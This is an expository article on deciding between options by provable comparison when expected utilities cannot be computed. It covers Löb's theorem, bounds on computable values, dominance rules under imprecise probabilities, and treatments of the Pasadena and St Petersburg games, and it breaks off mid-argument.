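# Deciding by provable comparison when expected utilities cannot be computed

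## Background: expected utility, formal proof and Löb's theorem

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, firm or computer program, should choose when it is uncertain what its options will lead to. The standard rule is to calculate each option's expected utility, which is the average of its possible utilities weighted by their probabilities, and choose the option with the highest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), this is the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, which concerns choosing means to one's ends.

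Maximizing expected utility requires a number for each option, and sometimes the agent cannot compute it. Deciding by provable comparison is a family of rules for those cases. The agent acts on a proof that one option beats another, a proven bound on an option's value, or a proof that an option is good enough. The problems come from decision theory and the tools from mathematical logic, above all Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955.

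### Expected utility

A utility is a number that measures how much an agent prefers an outcome. For an action A, the expected utility is

EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6. With the umbrella the walker stays dry but encumbered in any weather, which has utility 5. Without it the walker gets wet if it rains (utility 0) and walks dry and free if it does not (utility 10). So

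- EU(take) = 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5
- EU(leave) = 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

and the walker should take the umbrella. Now change the utilities to 4 for dry and encumbered, 2 for wet, and 8 for dry and free. The walker still ranks the three outcomes in the same order, but taking the umbrella now has expected utility 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so the advice flips. A ranking of outcomes is therefore not enough to rank options under uncertainty. The sizes of the gaps between outcomes matter too.

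### Four reasons the calculation can be unavailable

The sum that defines an expected utility may have no value. In the Pasadena game, which the philosophers Nover and Hájek proposed in 2004, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. Tails on the first toss wins $2, on the second loses $2, on the third wins $8/3, on the fourth loses $4, and so on. If a dollar is worth one unit of utility, the payoffs weighted by their probabilities are 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …. Their sum approaches about 0.69 in that order, but reordering the terms can make it approach any other number or grow without limit, and the definition of expected utility does not specify an order.

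This problem also arises outside contrived games. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) considers agents that assign probabilities to hypotheses according to the programs that generate them, giving more weight to shorter programs. If such an agent has a computable utility function, its expected utilities converge only if the function is bounded. Without a bound, there are always hypotheses whose utilities grow faster than their probabilities shrink.

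In other cases the value exists but no program computes it. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a certain computer program eventually halts. Whether the program halts is a mathematical fact, so for an ideal reasoner the ticket is worth either $1 or nothing. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine whether every program halts, so no program can correctly price every such ticket. The same problem affects AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a general learning agent, which weighs all computable environments and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) note in *Embedded Agency* that AIXI is not itself computable, although the environments it considers are.

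Other sums can be computed but are not worth the trouble. Lopez-Wild explains in *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem* that computability theory concerns what a machine can do with any finite amount of time and memory, while complexity theory concerns what it can do with limited amounts. Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, give the example of a person who must say whether a given number is prime. A right answer wins $1,000, a wrong answer loses $1,000, and saying "pass" earns $1. A guess at even odds is worth nothing on average, so passing beats guessing. Working out the answer beats passing only if the work costs less than $999, and for a long number with no computer at hand it may well cost more.

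The most awkward case is when an option's value depends on what the agent itself will decide. On one common definition, the probability of an outcome given an action is the probability that both occur divided by the probability of the action. Suppose the walker is a robot that has studied its own code and concluded that it will take the umbrella. The probability that it leaves the umbrella is then 0, and the probability that it gets wet given that it leaves the umbrella is 0/0. Demski and Garrabrant use this division by zero to show why self-knowledge causes problems for ordinary decision theory.

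Leonard Savage's definition of expected utility does not need probabilities for actions, but it assumes a table that gives the outcome of every action in every state of the world. The probability of an outcome under an action is the total probability of the states, such as rain, in which the action would lead to that outcome. An agent that is part of the world it reasons about does not start with such a table, because its own action is one more fact about that world.

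The problem is harder when an agent has to reason about a successor, meaning a later version of itself or a new agent that it builds to act in its place. If the agent could work out in advance every choice that a smarter successor would make, the successor would hardly be smarter. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) connects its results on verifying self-modifications to research on this difficulty, which looks for ways to reason about successors without inconsistency or excessive conservatism.

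### Choosing needs only an ordering

To choose between two options, an agent needs to know which is better. It can sometimes know this without knowing how good either one is.

The Altadena game, also due to Nover and Hájek, is the Pasadena game with every payoff a dollar higher. Neither game has a well-defined expected utility, but Altadena pays more however the coin lands. Similarly, a ticket that pays the same as the $1 halting ticket plus 10 cents, whether or not the program halts, is better than the original, and we can see this without solving the halting problem. In both cases, a short proof settles the comparison without determining the value of either option.

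Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, builds a decision theory that orders acts without requiring a numerical value for each one. It starts with a restricted dominance principle, which covers cases where one act is plainly better than another. It then extends the ordering with the rule that if an agent ought to prefer A to B and be indifferent between B and C, it ought to prefer A to C.

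Some reasonable orderings cannot be represented by real numbers. Easwaran imagines someone entering heaven who can choose a whole number for each of infinitely many days, setting how good that day will be. Say that one sequence of days is better than another if it is higher on all but finitely many days. For any countable list of sequences, there is then a sequence better than everything on the list. But any set of real numbers with no largest member contains a countable list such that no member of the set is greater than everything on the list. So no assignment of real numbers can reproduce the ordering, though many of its comparisons are easy to make.

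Expected utility can remain the standard for choice even when an agent cannot compute it. Lopez-Wild quotes the philosopher James Joyce, for whom expected utility theory describes "right-making characteristics" rather than a procedure for deliberating. On that view, an agent that proves one option better than another has met the standard without computing their expected utilities.

However, Easwaran's ordering leaves some pairs of acts unranked, either because they are incomparable or because the theory does not yet cover them. An agent that relies on proofs can rank even fewer pairs, since a true comparison can have no proof, or only one that is too long to find in time. A usable rule must therefore also specify what the agent does when it has no proof.

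### Formal systems, soundness and Peano arithmetic

An agent that acts on proofs needs an exact notion of proof, which a formal system defines. A formal system consists of rules for which strings of symbols count as statements, a set of initial statements called axioms, and rules of inference for deriving new statements from old ones. For example, the rule modus ponens derives B from A and "if A then B". A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a rule of inference. It proves the last statement on the list.

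All this depends on the arrangement of symbols and not on their meaning, so a program can check a proof, and it can also search for one. Fenner (2007), in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem for Computer Users*, describes the crudest method, running through all strings of text in order of length and checking each one. With a standard character set there are 256 strings of length one, 65,536 of length two, and so on. The search will eventually reach a proof if the statement has one. Otherwise it runs forever, and the program never gets a signal to stop.

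A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is sound if it proves only true statements. An agent that acts on what it has proved needs soundness, the stronger property, because a consistent system can prove false statements about what a program will do, as an example below shows.

Proof-based agents choose an action because they have found a formal proof about what that action leads to. Most work on them uses Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard formal system for the natural numbers, or a closely related system. PA's axioms cover zero, the step from each number to the next, addition, multiplication and induction, the principle that if a property holds of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, then it holds of every natural number.

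An agent can reason about umbrellas or money in a theory of whole numbers because numbers can encode text, including programs and proofs. *What If Turing Had Preceded Gödel?* (Oberhoff, 2024) gives a condensed demonstration that PA can represent every computable function. In particular, if a program halts with some output after some number of steps, PA proves that it does. An agent whose situation is itself a program can therefore formulate questions about that situation in PA.

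The same encoding allows PA to express facts about its own proofs. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, distinguishes "PA ⊢ P" from "□P", which are easily confused. "PA ⊢ P" is a statement made from outside PA that a PA proof of P exists. "□P" is a sentence of arithmetic within PA which states that some number encodes a PA proof of P, so it can appear as a line in a PA proof. It sets no limit on the length of the proof of P.

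### Programs and sentences that refer to themselves

A program cannot contain a full quotation of its own text, because the quotation would have to contain itself. Programmers get around this with a technique called quining. The program contains a template with a blank in it and an instruction to fill the blank with a quotation of the template. Following the instruction produces the program's complete text, which the program can then use in any computation, including a search for proofs about its own output.

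The same trick works for sentences. Let S be a program that takes a formula with a blank and fills the blank with a quotation of that formula. For any property that PA can express, let F be the formula "S, run on ___, outputs a sentence with this property". Running S on F outputs a sentence G, which states that S, run on F, outputs a sentence with this property. Since that output is G itself, PA proves that G holds if and only if G has the property. This result is called the diagonal lemma, or fixed-point theorem.

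Self-reference of this kind leads quickly to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. In a version close to Fenner's, a program searches for a PA proof that the program itself never halts, and halts as soon as it finds one. If it halted, PA would prove both that it never halts, because the program would have found such a proof, and that it does halt, because PA can verify any finite run. So if PA is consistent, the program never halts, and PA does not prove this.

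If we add to PA the axiom that this same program halts, the new system is still consistent, because PA cannot prove that the program never halts. But the system is unsound, because the program in fact never halts.

In a formal system, "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. When A is false, the conditional is true no matter what B is. Suppose the robot in fact takes its umbrella. Then "if the robot leaves the umbrella, it wins a million dollars" is true, and so is "if the robot leaves the umbrella, it loses a million dollars". In ordinary speech both would sound absurd, because a listener would take them as claims about what would have happened. The formal conditional carries no such information. An agent that treats it as such a claim can be badly misled, and this is the root of the spurious proofs that trouble proof-based agents. Because a false statement implies every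 statement, a system that proves a contradiction also proves everything it can express.

### Löb's theorem

If PA is sound, then everything it proves is true. So for every sentence P, the conditional □P → P ("if P is provable, then P") is true. It would be natural to expect PA to prove all these conditionals. It does not. Löb's theorem states:

If PA ⊢ □P → P, then PA ⊢ P.

In other words, PA proves "if P is provable, then P" only when it already proves P outright.

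The theorem answered a question that Leon Henkin posed in 1952, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts. Gödel had studied a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability. Henkin asked whether a sentence H equivalent to its own provability, so that PA ⊢ H ↔ □H, is provable. The answer is not obvious, since H could be provable and true, or unprovable and false, without any conflict. PA proves □H → H, so by Löb's theorem PA proves H.

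The proof needs three facts about □, which hold for all sentences A and B:

- D1: if PA ⊢ A, then PA ⊢ □A.
- D2: PA ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- D3: PA ⊢ □A → □□A.

D1 holds because PA can verify any particular proof. Within PA, D2 formalizes modus ponens and D3 formalizes the reasoning behind D1. *A note on derivability conditions* credits D1 and D2 to David Hilbert and Paul Bernays, and D3 to Löb.

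Now assume that PA ⊢ □P → P. The argument runs as follows.

1. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence L such that PA ⊢ L ↔ (□L → P). Roughly, L amounts to "if L is provable, then P".
2. Take the left-to-right half of step 1 and apply D1: PA ⊢ □(L → (□L → P)).
3. Apply D2 twice: PA ⊢ □L → (□□L → □P).
4. By D3, PA ⊢ □L → □□L. Together with step 3 this gives PA ⊢ □L → □P.
5. By the assumption, PA ⊢ □P → P. Together with step 4 this gives PA ⊢ □L → P.
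6. The conclusion of step 5 is the right-hand side of step 1, so PA ⊢ L.
7. By D1, PA ⊢ □L.
8. Steps 5 and 7 give PA ⊢ P.

The assumption enters only at step 5. Everything before that is available for any P whatever, true or false.

A small program shows why Löb's theorem matters for agents. The program searches for a PA proof of the sentence P, "this program prints 1", and prints 1 if it finds one. It does print 1, although it might seem that the program could wait forever for a proof that depends on its own success. PA can verify how the program works, so PA proves that if P is provable, the program finds the proof and prints 1. This is □P → P. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves P, and the program finds that proof.

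Löb's theorem thus turns a proof that "a proof of P would make P true" into a proof of P. Whether this is desirable depends on P. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI agents, gave a similar reason for its interest in the theorem. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced an exposition by Patrick LaVictoire, which explains that the theorem illustrates the self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe.

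### Gödel's second incompleteness theorem

Let P be a contradiction, such as 0 = 1, and write it ⊥. The conditional □⊥ → ⊥ is then equivalent to ¬□⊥, which expresses inside PA that PA does not prove a contradiction, i.e. that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves ⊥. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

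The step is short, so its absence from Löb's paper is surprising, as Heck (2012) points out in *The Derivability Conditions*. Heck also mentions a suggestion that Georg Kreisel was the first to take the step.

An agent cannot easily avoid the result by reasoning in some other system. Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, checked both incompleteness theorems in the proof-checking language Lean 4. Their version of the second theorem covers every consistent theory of arithmetic that has a suitably simple set of axioms and is at least as strong as IΣ₁, a fragment of PA with restricted induction. Adding PA's consistency as a new axiom does not help, because the enlarged system, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency. An agent also cannot prove in general that whatever its own proof system proves is true, which is the Löbian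 obstacle to trusting a successor that uses the same system.

PA proves Löb's theorem about itself, in the form □(□P → P) → □P. Adding this formula as an axiom to a basic logic of □ gives a system called GL, after Gödel and Löb. Its formulas are built from sentence letters, □ and the logical connectives. Robert Solovay showed in 1976 that GL proves exactly those formulas that PA proves under every interpretation of the letters. Saitou and Noguchi also checked Solovay's theorem in Lean. Unlike PA, GL is decidable, meaning that a program can determine whether any given formula is a theorem.

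## Comparing options by bounds and by differences

An agent that cannot write down an option's exact expected utility can often find one fraction below it and another above it. A real number is computable if some program, given any margin of error, outputs a rational number within that margin of it. Both √2 and π are computable, although no program can finish writing out their digits. When two options have computable expected utilities, the agent can try to rank them by tightening the bounds on each. If the bounds don't show which option is better, the agent can sometimes work out the difference between the options directly.

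### Narrowing intervals until they separate

Suppose option A is worth √2 + √3 and option B is worth π. The agent computes an interval with rational endpoints around each value and keeps shrinking both intervals. At a width of 0.1, both values lie in [3.1, 3.2]. At 0.01, both lie in [3.14, 3.15]. At 0.001, A lies in [3.146, 3.147] and B in [3.141, 3.142]. The intervals no longer overlap, so A is better, and anyone can check the final step by comparing two fractions, 3.146 and 3.142.

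If two options' values differ by d, their intervals separate by the time both are narrower than d/2. The agent does not know d beforehand, so it cannot predict how long the search will take, but the search does end. *The physical Church-Turing thesis and non deterministic computation over the real numbers* (2023) states the same fact for a single number. If a real number is strictly positive, there is an effective way to prove it. The lower bounds on the number converge to it, so one of them eventually rises above zero. Here the number is the difference between the two options' values.

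If the values are equal, the intervals overlap forever. *Computability and analysis* (2012) recounts that the mathematician Émile Borel noticed this problem around 1912. He observed that computing two unequal numbers precisely enough will show that they differ, but that in general we do not know in advance whether they do.

No algorithm can detect every tie, even between options whose values are computable. Given any program M, let option A be worth 2⁻ⁿ if M halts at step n and 0 if M never halts, and let option B be worth 0. A's value is computable, since running M for k steps determines it to within 2⁻ᵏ. A and B are tied exactly when M never halts, so a program that could recognize every tie could also solve the halting problem. An agent can still prove some ties, for example when two options plainly lead to the same calculation.

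Lopez-Wild's definition of a computable preference has the same asymmetry. For any simple gamble, meaning one with finitely many outcomes from a fixed list and rational probabilities, one program can list every gamble the agent strictly prefers to it, and another can list every gamble the agent likes strictly less. A gamble that never appears on either list is a tie, but the agent can never be sure of that. Even so, Lopez-Wild proves that if these preferences also satisfy the standard axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, a program can compute from them a utility function whose expectation the agent maximizes.

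To be sure of finishing, an agent can accept a small loss. It chooses a tolerance ε, shrinks every interval to a width of at most ε, and takes the option with the highest lower bound. Suppose it takes C when the best option is in fact D. Then

value of C ≥ lower bound of C ≥ lower bound of D ≥ value of D − ε,

so the agent loses at most ε. In the example with ε = 0.01, both options have a lower bound of 3.14 and the agent may take either. If it takes B, it loses about 0.005. Two agents with the same options and the same ε may choose differently, because their programs approximate the values in different ways, but neither can lose more than ε.

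### Options with lower bounds only

Some values have computable lower bounds that converge to them, but no computable upper bounds that do. *Subshifts on groups and computable analysis* (2025) gives an example based on the halting problem. In a simple version, all programs are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and c is the sum of 2⁻ᵉ over every e for which program e halts. We can approximate c from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer, and adding 2⁻ᵉ when program e halts. The running total never falls and converges to c.

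Suppose we also had a program that produced upper bounds converging to c. To find out whether program 10 halts, we could wait until the upper bound and the running total were less than 2⁻¹⁰ apart. If program 10 had not halted by then, it never would, because its halting would push the total above the upper bound. The same method would tell us whether any given program halts, which no program can do.

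To prove by bounds that A is better than B, an agent needs a lower bound on A and an upper bound on B. If both options have only lower bounds, the agent can never conclude that A is better, because B's bound may still rise. Choosing the option with the highest lower bound also no longer limits the loss, because an option whose lower bound is still 0.3 after a year of computing may be worth 0.9. The agent can still confirm that an option exceeds a fixed threshold, which is all that a satisficer needs.

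Subtracting the approximations does not help. According to *Singular Linear Differential-Algebraic Equations with Constant Coefficients Necessarily Admit Non-Computable Solutions* (2026), there are numbers a and b, both with computable lower bounds that converge to them, for which no program can compute bounds that converge to a − b from below or from above. But the agent can compare c with c + 0.1 as easily as it compares the two halting tickets, because it knows the difference from how the options are set up.

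### Dominance

Several rules use this kind of structure. They describe an option by its outcome in each state, where a state is a way the world might be that determines the option's outcome.

Option A *statewise dominates* option B if A's outcome is at least as good as B's in every state and better in at least one. The agent can establish this without probabilities. Easwaran's theory starts from a stricter relation, which requires A to be better in every state. Easwaran prefers it because the weaker relation conflicts with some of the indifference principles the theory adds later.

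Statewise dominance can mislead an agent whose choice affects which state is likely. Meacham's *Difference Minimizing Theory* gives an example with two states. The first act pays 2 in the first state and −1 in the second, and the second act pays 1 and −2, so the first act pays one unit more in each state. But suppose the first state has a probability of 0.1 if the agent chooses the first act and 0.9 if it chooses the second. Then the first act has an expected utility of −0.7, and the second has 0.7. The rest of this discussion assumes that the choice does not affect the probabilities, unless stated otherwise. An agent whose bounds depend on its own reasoning also faces the problem of spurious proofs.

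Option A *stochastically dominates* option B if, for every level x, A is at least as likely as B to yield a utility of x or more, and for some level it is more likely. Suppose a fair coin is tossed. A yields a utility of 2 on heads, B yields 1 on tails, and each yields 0 otherwise. Neither option statewise dominates the other, since A yields more on heads and B yields more on tails. But A stochastically dominates B, because A gives an even chance of 2 while B gives only an even chance of 1.

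Stochastic dominance requires probabilities, but an agent may know only that a probability lies within some range. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares several rules for this situation. Under *interval dominance*, A beats B if A's lowest possible expected utility is higher than B's highest. Under *maximality*, A beats B if A has the higher expected utility under every probability in the range, and an option is maximal if no other option beats it.

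The two rules can disagree even in a very simple case. Let p be the probability of an event E, and suppose the agent knows only that p lies between 0.2 and 0.8. Option A pays 11 if E happens and 1 otherwise. Option B pays 10 if E happens and 0 otherwise. Then

- EU(A) = 11p + (1 − p) = 1 + 10p, which ranges from 3 to 9
- EU(B) = 10p, which ranges from 2 to 8
- EU(A) − EU(B) = 1 for every p

The intervals [3, 9] and [2, 8] overlap, so interval dominance does not rank the options. But A is better than B by exactly 1 whatever p is. A could be worth 3 while B is worth 8 only if p were 0.2 and 0.8 at once. More computing will not shrink the intervals, because their width comes from the agent's ignorance of p.

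Statewise dominance also settles this case, since A pays one unit more whether or not E happens. Maximality can also settle cases that statewise dominance cannot. Let C pay 16 if E happens and 0 otherwise. C does not statewise dominate A, because A pays more if E does not happen. The expected utility of C ranges from 3.2 to 12.8, which overlaps with A's range. But EU(C) − EU(A) = 5p − (1 − p) = 6p − 1, which is 0.2 at p = 0.2 and increases with p. C is therefore better than A under every probability the agent considers possible.

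### How much the rules leave open

Troffaes illustrates the rules with a coin whose probability of landing heads is somewhere between 0.28 and 0.70. The agent has six options, none of which statewise dominates another. The table gives each option's payoffs, its range of expected utilities, and which rules keep it. The last column shows whether the option is E-admissible, meaning that it has the highest expected utility for at least one probability in the range.

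| Option | Heads | Tails | Expected utility | Interval dominance | Maximality | E-admissibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 | kept | kept | kept |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 | kept | kept | kept |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 | kept | kept | kept |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 | rejected | rejected | rejected |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | kept | kept | rejected |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 | kept | rejected | rejected |

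Interval dominance rejects only option 4, whose highest possible expected utility is below option 5's lowest. Maximality also rejects option 6, because option 1 has a higher expected utility at every probability in the range, although only by 0.02 when the probability of heads is 0.70.

Option 5 is maximal because no single option beats it under every probability. But suppose the agent picks at random, taking option 2 with a probability of 20% and option 3 with a probability of 80%. It then expects 2.4 whether the coin lands heads or tails, which is more than the 2.35 it would get from option 5. Troffaes therefore suggests that option 5 should perhaps not count as optimal.

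A common objection to such rules is that they permit too many options. Five of the six options survive interval dominance, and Troffaes calls the set it leaves "arguably too large". If the agent knew nothing about the coin, interval dominance and maximality would both keep all six.

An agent could avoid the problem by always taking the option with the highest lower bound, which here is option 5. When every interval is at most ε wide, an agent following this rule loses at most ε. But the intervals here are wide, and if the probability of heads is 0.28, the agent loses 0.53 by taking option 5 instead of option 2. The rule also usually selects a single option even when the agent is completely ignorant, so getting a single answer doesn't show that the agent knows anything about the probabilities. Under interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility, by contrast, the set of permitted options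 shrinks as the agent narrows the range of probabilities.

The objection is strongest against interval dominance, which keeps option 6 even though the agent can prove that option 1 is better. The advantage of interval dominance is that it requires fewer bounds. For n options it requires 2n, while maximality requires n² − n bounds on differences. With 100 options, that is 200 bounds compared with 9,900. Since interval dominance never rejects a maximal option, Troffaes recommends it as a first filter before comparisons that take more computation.

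Some pairs of options remain unranked, which is not the same as being tied. The event E from earlier has a probability p between 0.2 and 0.8. Suppose option D pays 10 if E does *not* happen. The expected utility of D minus that of B is 10 − 20p, which ranges from −6 to 6, so neither option beats the other. If they were tied, adding one unit to B would make it better than D. Option A is B plus one unit, but the expected utility of D minus that of A ranges from −7 to 5, so D is unranked against A too, even though A is better than B.

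This can leave a careless agent worse off. If it holds A, it may swap A for D, since neither is provably better, and then swap D for B for the same reason. But B yields one unit less than A whatever happens. The agent can avoid this by remembering the options it has given up and refusing any swap for something provably worse than one of them.

Options can be incomparable for reasons other than unknown probabilities. Easwaran mentions an agent choosing between life in the army and life in the priesthood, which may be too different to compare overall. Easwaran also designs the ordering so that later extensions add verdicts without reversing earlier ones. An agent can therefore safely act on a comparison before the theory is complete.

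### Games with no finite expected utility

Unlike the options in the examples so far, some gambles have no definite expected utility even when the probabilities are fixed. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. If this takes n tosses, the player receives 2ⁿ⁻¹ units of utility, so the possible payoffs are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The probability of n tosses is 1/2ⁿ, so each possible length of the game contributes 2ⁿ⁻¹/2ⁿ = 1/2 to the expected utility. There are infinitely many possible lengths, so the sum is infinite.

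The Petrograd game, which the philosopher Mark Colyvan introduced, pays one unit more than the St Petersburg game however the coin lands. Both games have infinite expected utility, so a rule that compares only expected utilities permits either, even though the Petrograd game statewise dominates the St Petersburg game.

The Pasadena game alternates gains with losses. In order of the number of tosses, the contributions to its expected utility are 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, which add up to the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. Now list the same contributions in a different order, taking one positive term and then two negative ones:

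1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/5 − 1/10 − 1/12 + …

Combining each positive term with the negative term right after it gives

1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/10 − 1/12 + …

which is the original series with every term halved. The sum is now about 0.35, although no payoff or probability has changed.

A similar method reaches any target. To get 10, we add positive terms until the total passes 10, then negative terms until it drops below 10, and keep alternating. The sum of the positive terms alone, 1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + …, grows without limit, and the sum of the negative terms alone falls without limit, so there are always enough of either kind left. The terms shrink toward zero, so the total overshoots 10 by less and less.

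An infinite sum therefore usually counts as an expected utility only if adding its terms in any order gives the same result. The Pasadena game fails this test, and so does the Altadena game, whose payoff is one unit higher in every state.

The standard axioms of decision theory do not determine how to value the Pasadena, Altadena and St Petersburg games. *Complex Expectations* (Hájek and Nover, 2008) discusses a proof by Terrence Fine that the axioms are consistent with any finite values for these games. An agent could even value Pasadena above Altadena without violating them. The obvious ranking, with Altadena above Pasadena, has to come from a dominance principle.

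We could rule out such games by denying that utilities can grow without limit. Easwaran objects that representation theorems, which derive utilities from axioms about preference, then require some upper bound but give no reason for any particular one.

### Relative expectation theory

Colyvan's proposal, in *Relative Expectation Theory* (2008), is to subtract before adding up. In the slightly extended form that Meacham gives, the relative expected utility of A over B is

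REU(A, B) = Σ P(s) × (U(A, s) − U(B, s)),

where the sum runs over all states s, and U(A, s) is the utility of A's outcome in state s. An infinite sum counts only if its result does not depend on the order of the terms. An option is permissible if its relative expected utility over every alternative is zero or more, and impermissible if its relative expected utility over some alternative is negative.

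Altadena exceeds Pasadena by 1 in every state, so the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. The same holds for Petrograd compared with St Petersburg. When both options have finite expected utilities, the formula gives EU(A) − EU(B), so it agrees with the standard rule. As with maximality, the agent takes the difference between the options first, so the part it could not evaluate cancels.

The cancellation depends on matching the options state by state. Suppose one coin determines the Altadena payoff and a second coin determines the Pasadena payoff. A state now specifies how many times each coin is tossed. The Altadena player does far better than the Pasadena player in some states and far worse in others. The positive and negative differences each add up to infinity, so REU is undefined. Yet each payoff has the same probability as it did with one coin, so it seems odd that a second coin should matter.

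Colyvan and Alan Hájek suggested pairing up states that have the same probability, such as three tosses of one coin with three tosses of the other. Meacham replies that if one of the coins is very slightly biased, the probabilities no longer match and the pairing fails, even though such a small bias should hardly affect what the agent ought to do.

The formula also needs a single probability for each state, so it does not apply when the agent's choice affects the probabilities. In Meacham's example, an agent can make a big bet, which wins 2 on tails and loses 2 on heads, or a small bet, which wins 1 on tails and loses 1 on heads. A friend named Smith tosses a fair coin unless Smith learns of a big bet, in which case Smith uses a coin that lands tails two thirds of the time. The big bet has an expected utility of 2/3 and the small bet has 0, so the standard rule ranks the big bet higher, but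 relative expectation theory gives no answer.

### Sorting the outcomes before comparing them

Meacham's solution is to stop matching outcomes by state. Take each option separately and sort its outcomes from worst to best. Lay them along a line from 0 to 1, giving each outcome a stretch as long as its probability. Let u_A(x) be the utility of A's outcome at point x on this line. The difference-minimizing value of A over B is then the area between the two curves, counting areas where B is higher as negative:

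∫₀¹ (u_A(x) − u_B(x)) dx

The name reflects how sorting brings the two curves as close together as possible, so fewer comparisons involve infinite areas on both sides.

The big bet's curve is −2 from 0 to 1/3 and 2 from 1/3 to 1. The small bet's curve is −1 from 0 to 1/2 and 1 from 1/2 to 1. Subtracting the small bet's curve from the big bet's gives −1 over a length of 1/3, then 3 over a length of 1/6, then 1 over a length of 1/2. That adds up to −1/3 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 2/3, which matches the difference in expected utility. In the two-coin version of Altadena against Pasadena, Altadena's sorted curve is one unit higher everywhere, so Altadena is better by 1, and the same is true however many coins there are.

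Sorting does not help with every comparison. If the alternative to the Pasadena game is doing nothing, there is little to cancel, and the areas above and below zero are both infinite. Meacham then borrows Easwaran's technique of leaving out all differences larger than some number n, calculating the area, and finding what it approaches as n grows. For Pasadena against nothing, the area approaches the natural logarithm of 2, so the agent should play. Easwaran adds a stability condition to ensure that adding the same amount to every outcome changes the result by exactly that amount.

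Meacham's final rule permits an option unless some alternative's advantage over it stays above zero for all large enough n, subject to the same kind of stability condition. The advantage does not have to converge. In one variant of the Pasadena game, the advantage of playing keeps varying between 1 and 2 as n grows, and the rule still requires the agent to play because the advantage stays above zero.

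The case for this last extension is weaker than the case for sorting. Meacham finds it plausible but admits that it is hard to give a principled argument for it, and Easwaran is agnostic about it. Easwaran had earlier proposed valuing the Pasadena game by its weak expectation, the number that the average payoff is increasingly likely to be near as the number of plays grows. Alexander (2011), in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, uses a modified version of the game to argue that weak expectations may be a very poor guide to the value of a single play. An agent that doubts the extension can use the sorted comparison without it and leave the Pasadena game unranked against doing nothing.

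### Objections to stochastic equivalence and dominance

Sorting removes all information about which state produces which outcome. Meacham's theory therefore implies *stochastic equivalence*, the principle that if two options have the same probabilities of yielding the same utilities, either both are permissible or neither is. It also implies that an option is impermissible if an available alternative stochastically dominates it. Several philosophers and statisticians have argued that these principles, though they sound obvious, fail when utilities have no upper limit.

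One argument uses a bet of double or nothing. The player plays the St Petersburg game, and then a second fair coin either doubles the winnings or wipes them out. The chances compare as follows:

| Utility | St Petersburg | Double or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 8 | 1/16 | 1/16 |

The rows continue in the same way, with equal chances in both columns. The plain game stochastically dominates double or nothing, and its difference-minimizing value over double or nothing is 1/2. So an agent choosing between them must refuse double or nothing. This seems strange, because the second coin offers a fair bet on whatever the player wins in the first stage.

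The result looks even stranger with a third option, nothing or double, which reverses the roles of heads and tails on the second coin. If the plain game would pay 4, one of the two bets pays 8 and the other pays 0. The average of the two bets equals the St Petersburg payoff in every state, so it is better than either bet alone.

Meacham accepts these consequences and rejects the intuitions against them. Replacing a payoff u with an even chance of 0 or 2u makes no difference if we do it finitely many times. But turning the St Petersburg game into double or nothing takes infinitely many replacements, and infinitely many can also turn a certain gain of 1 into a certain gain of 0. The first replacement gives an even chance of 0 or 2, the second turns the 2 into an even chance of 0 or 4, and so on. In the limit, the probability of winning anything is zero. So the critics cannot accept unlimited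 replacement either. Meacham thinks the principle that an average lies between the things it averages also holds only when there are finitely many states.

This reply shows that the intuition about fair bets is unreliable in infinite cases, but not that stochastic equivalence is reliable. Meacham defends stochastic equivalence by appealing to a conception of practical rationality. If an agent cares only about money, it is hard to see what could matter besides the amounts each option might pay and their probabilities. The philosopher Nicholas Smith rejects this conception, and the dispute remains open.

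Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane raised a more serious difficulty in 2009, with a proof that stochastic equivalence contradicts other plausible assumptions. Meacham's simplified version uses three games:

- S is the St Petersburg game.
- T doubles the St Petersburg payoff if a second coin lands heads, and pays 1 if it lands tails.
- V pays 1 if the second coin lands heads, and doubles the St Petersburg payoff if it lands tails.

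All three offer an even chance of 1, a 1/4 chance of 2, a 1/8 chance of 4, and so on. By stochastic equivalence, the agent should not prefer any of them to another. But in every state, one of T and V pays double the St Petersburg payoff and the other pays 1, so T + V = 2S + 1. The contradiction then follows in four steps:

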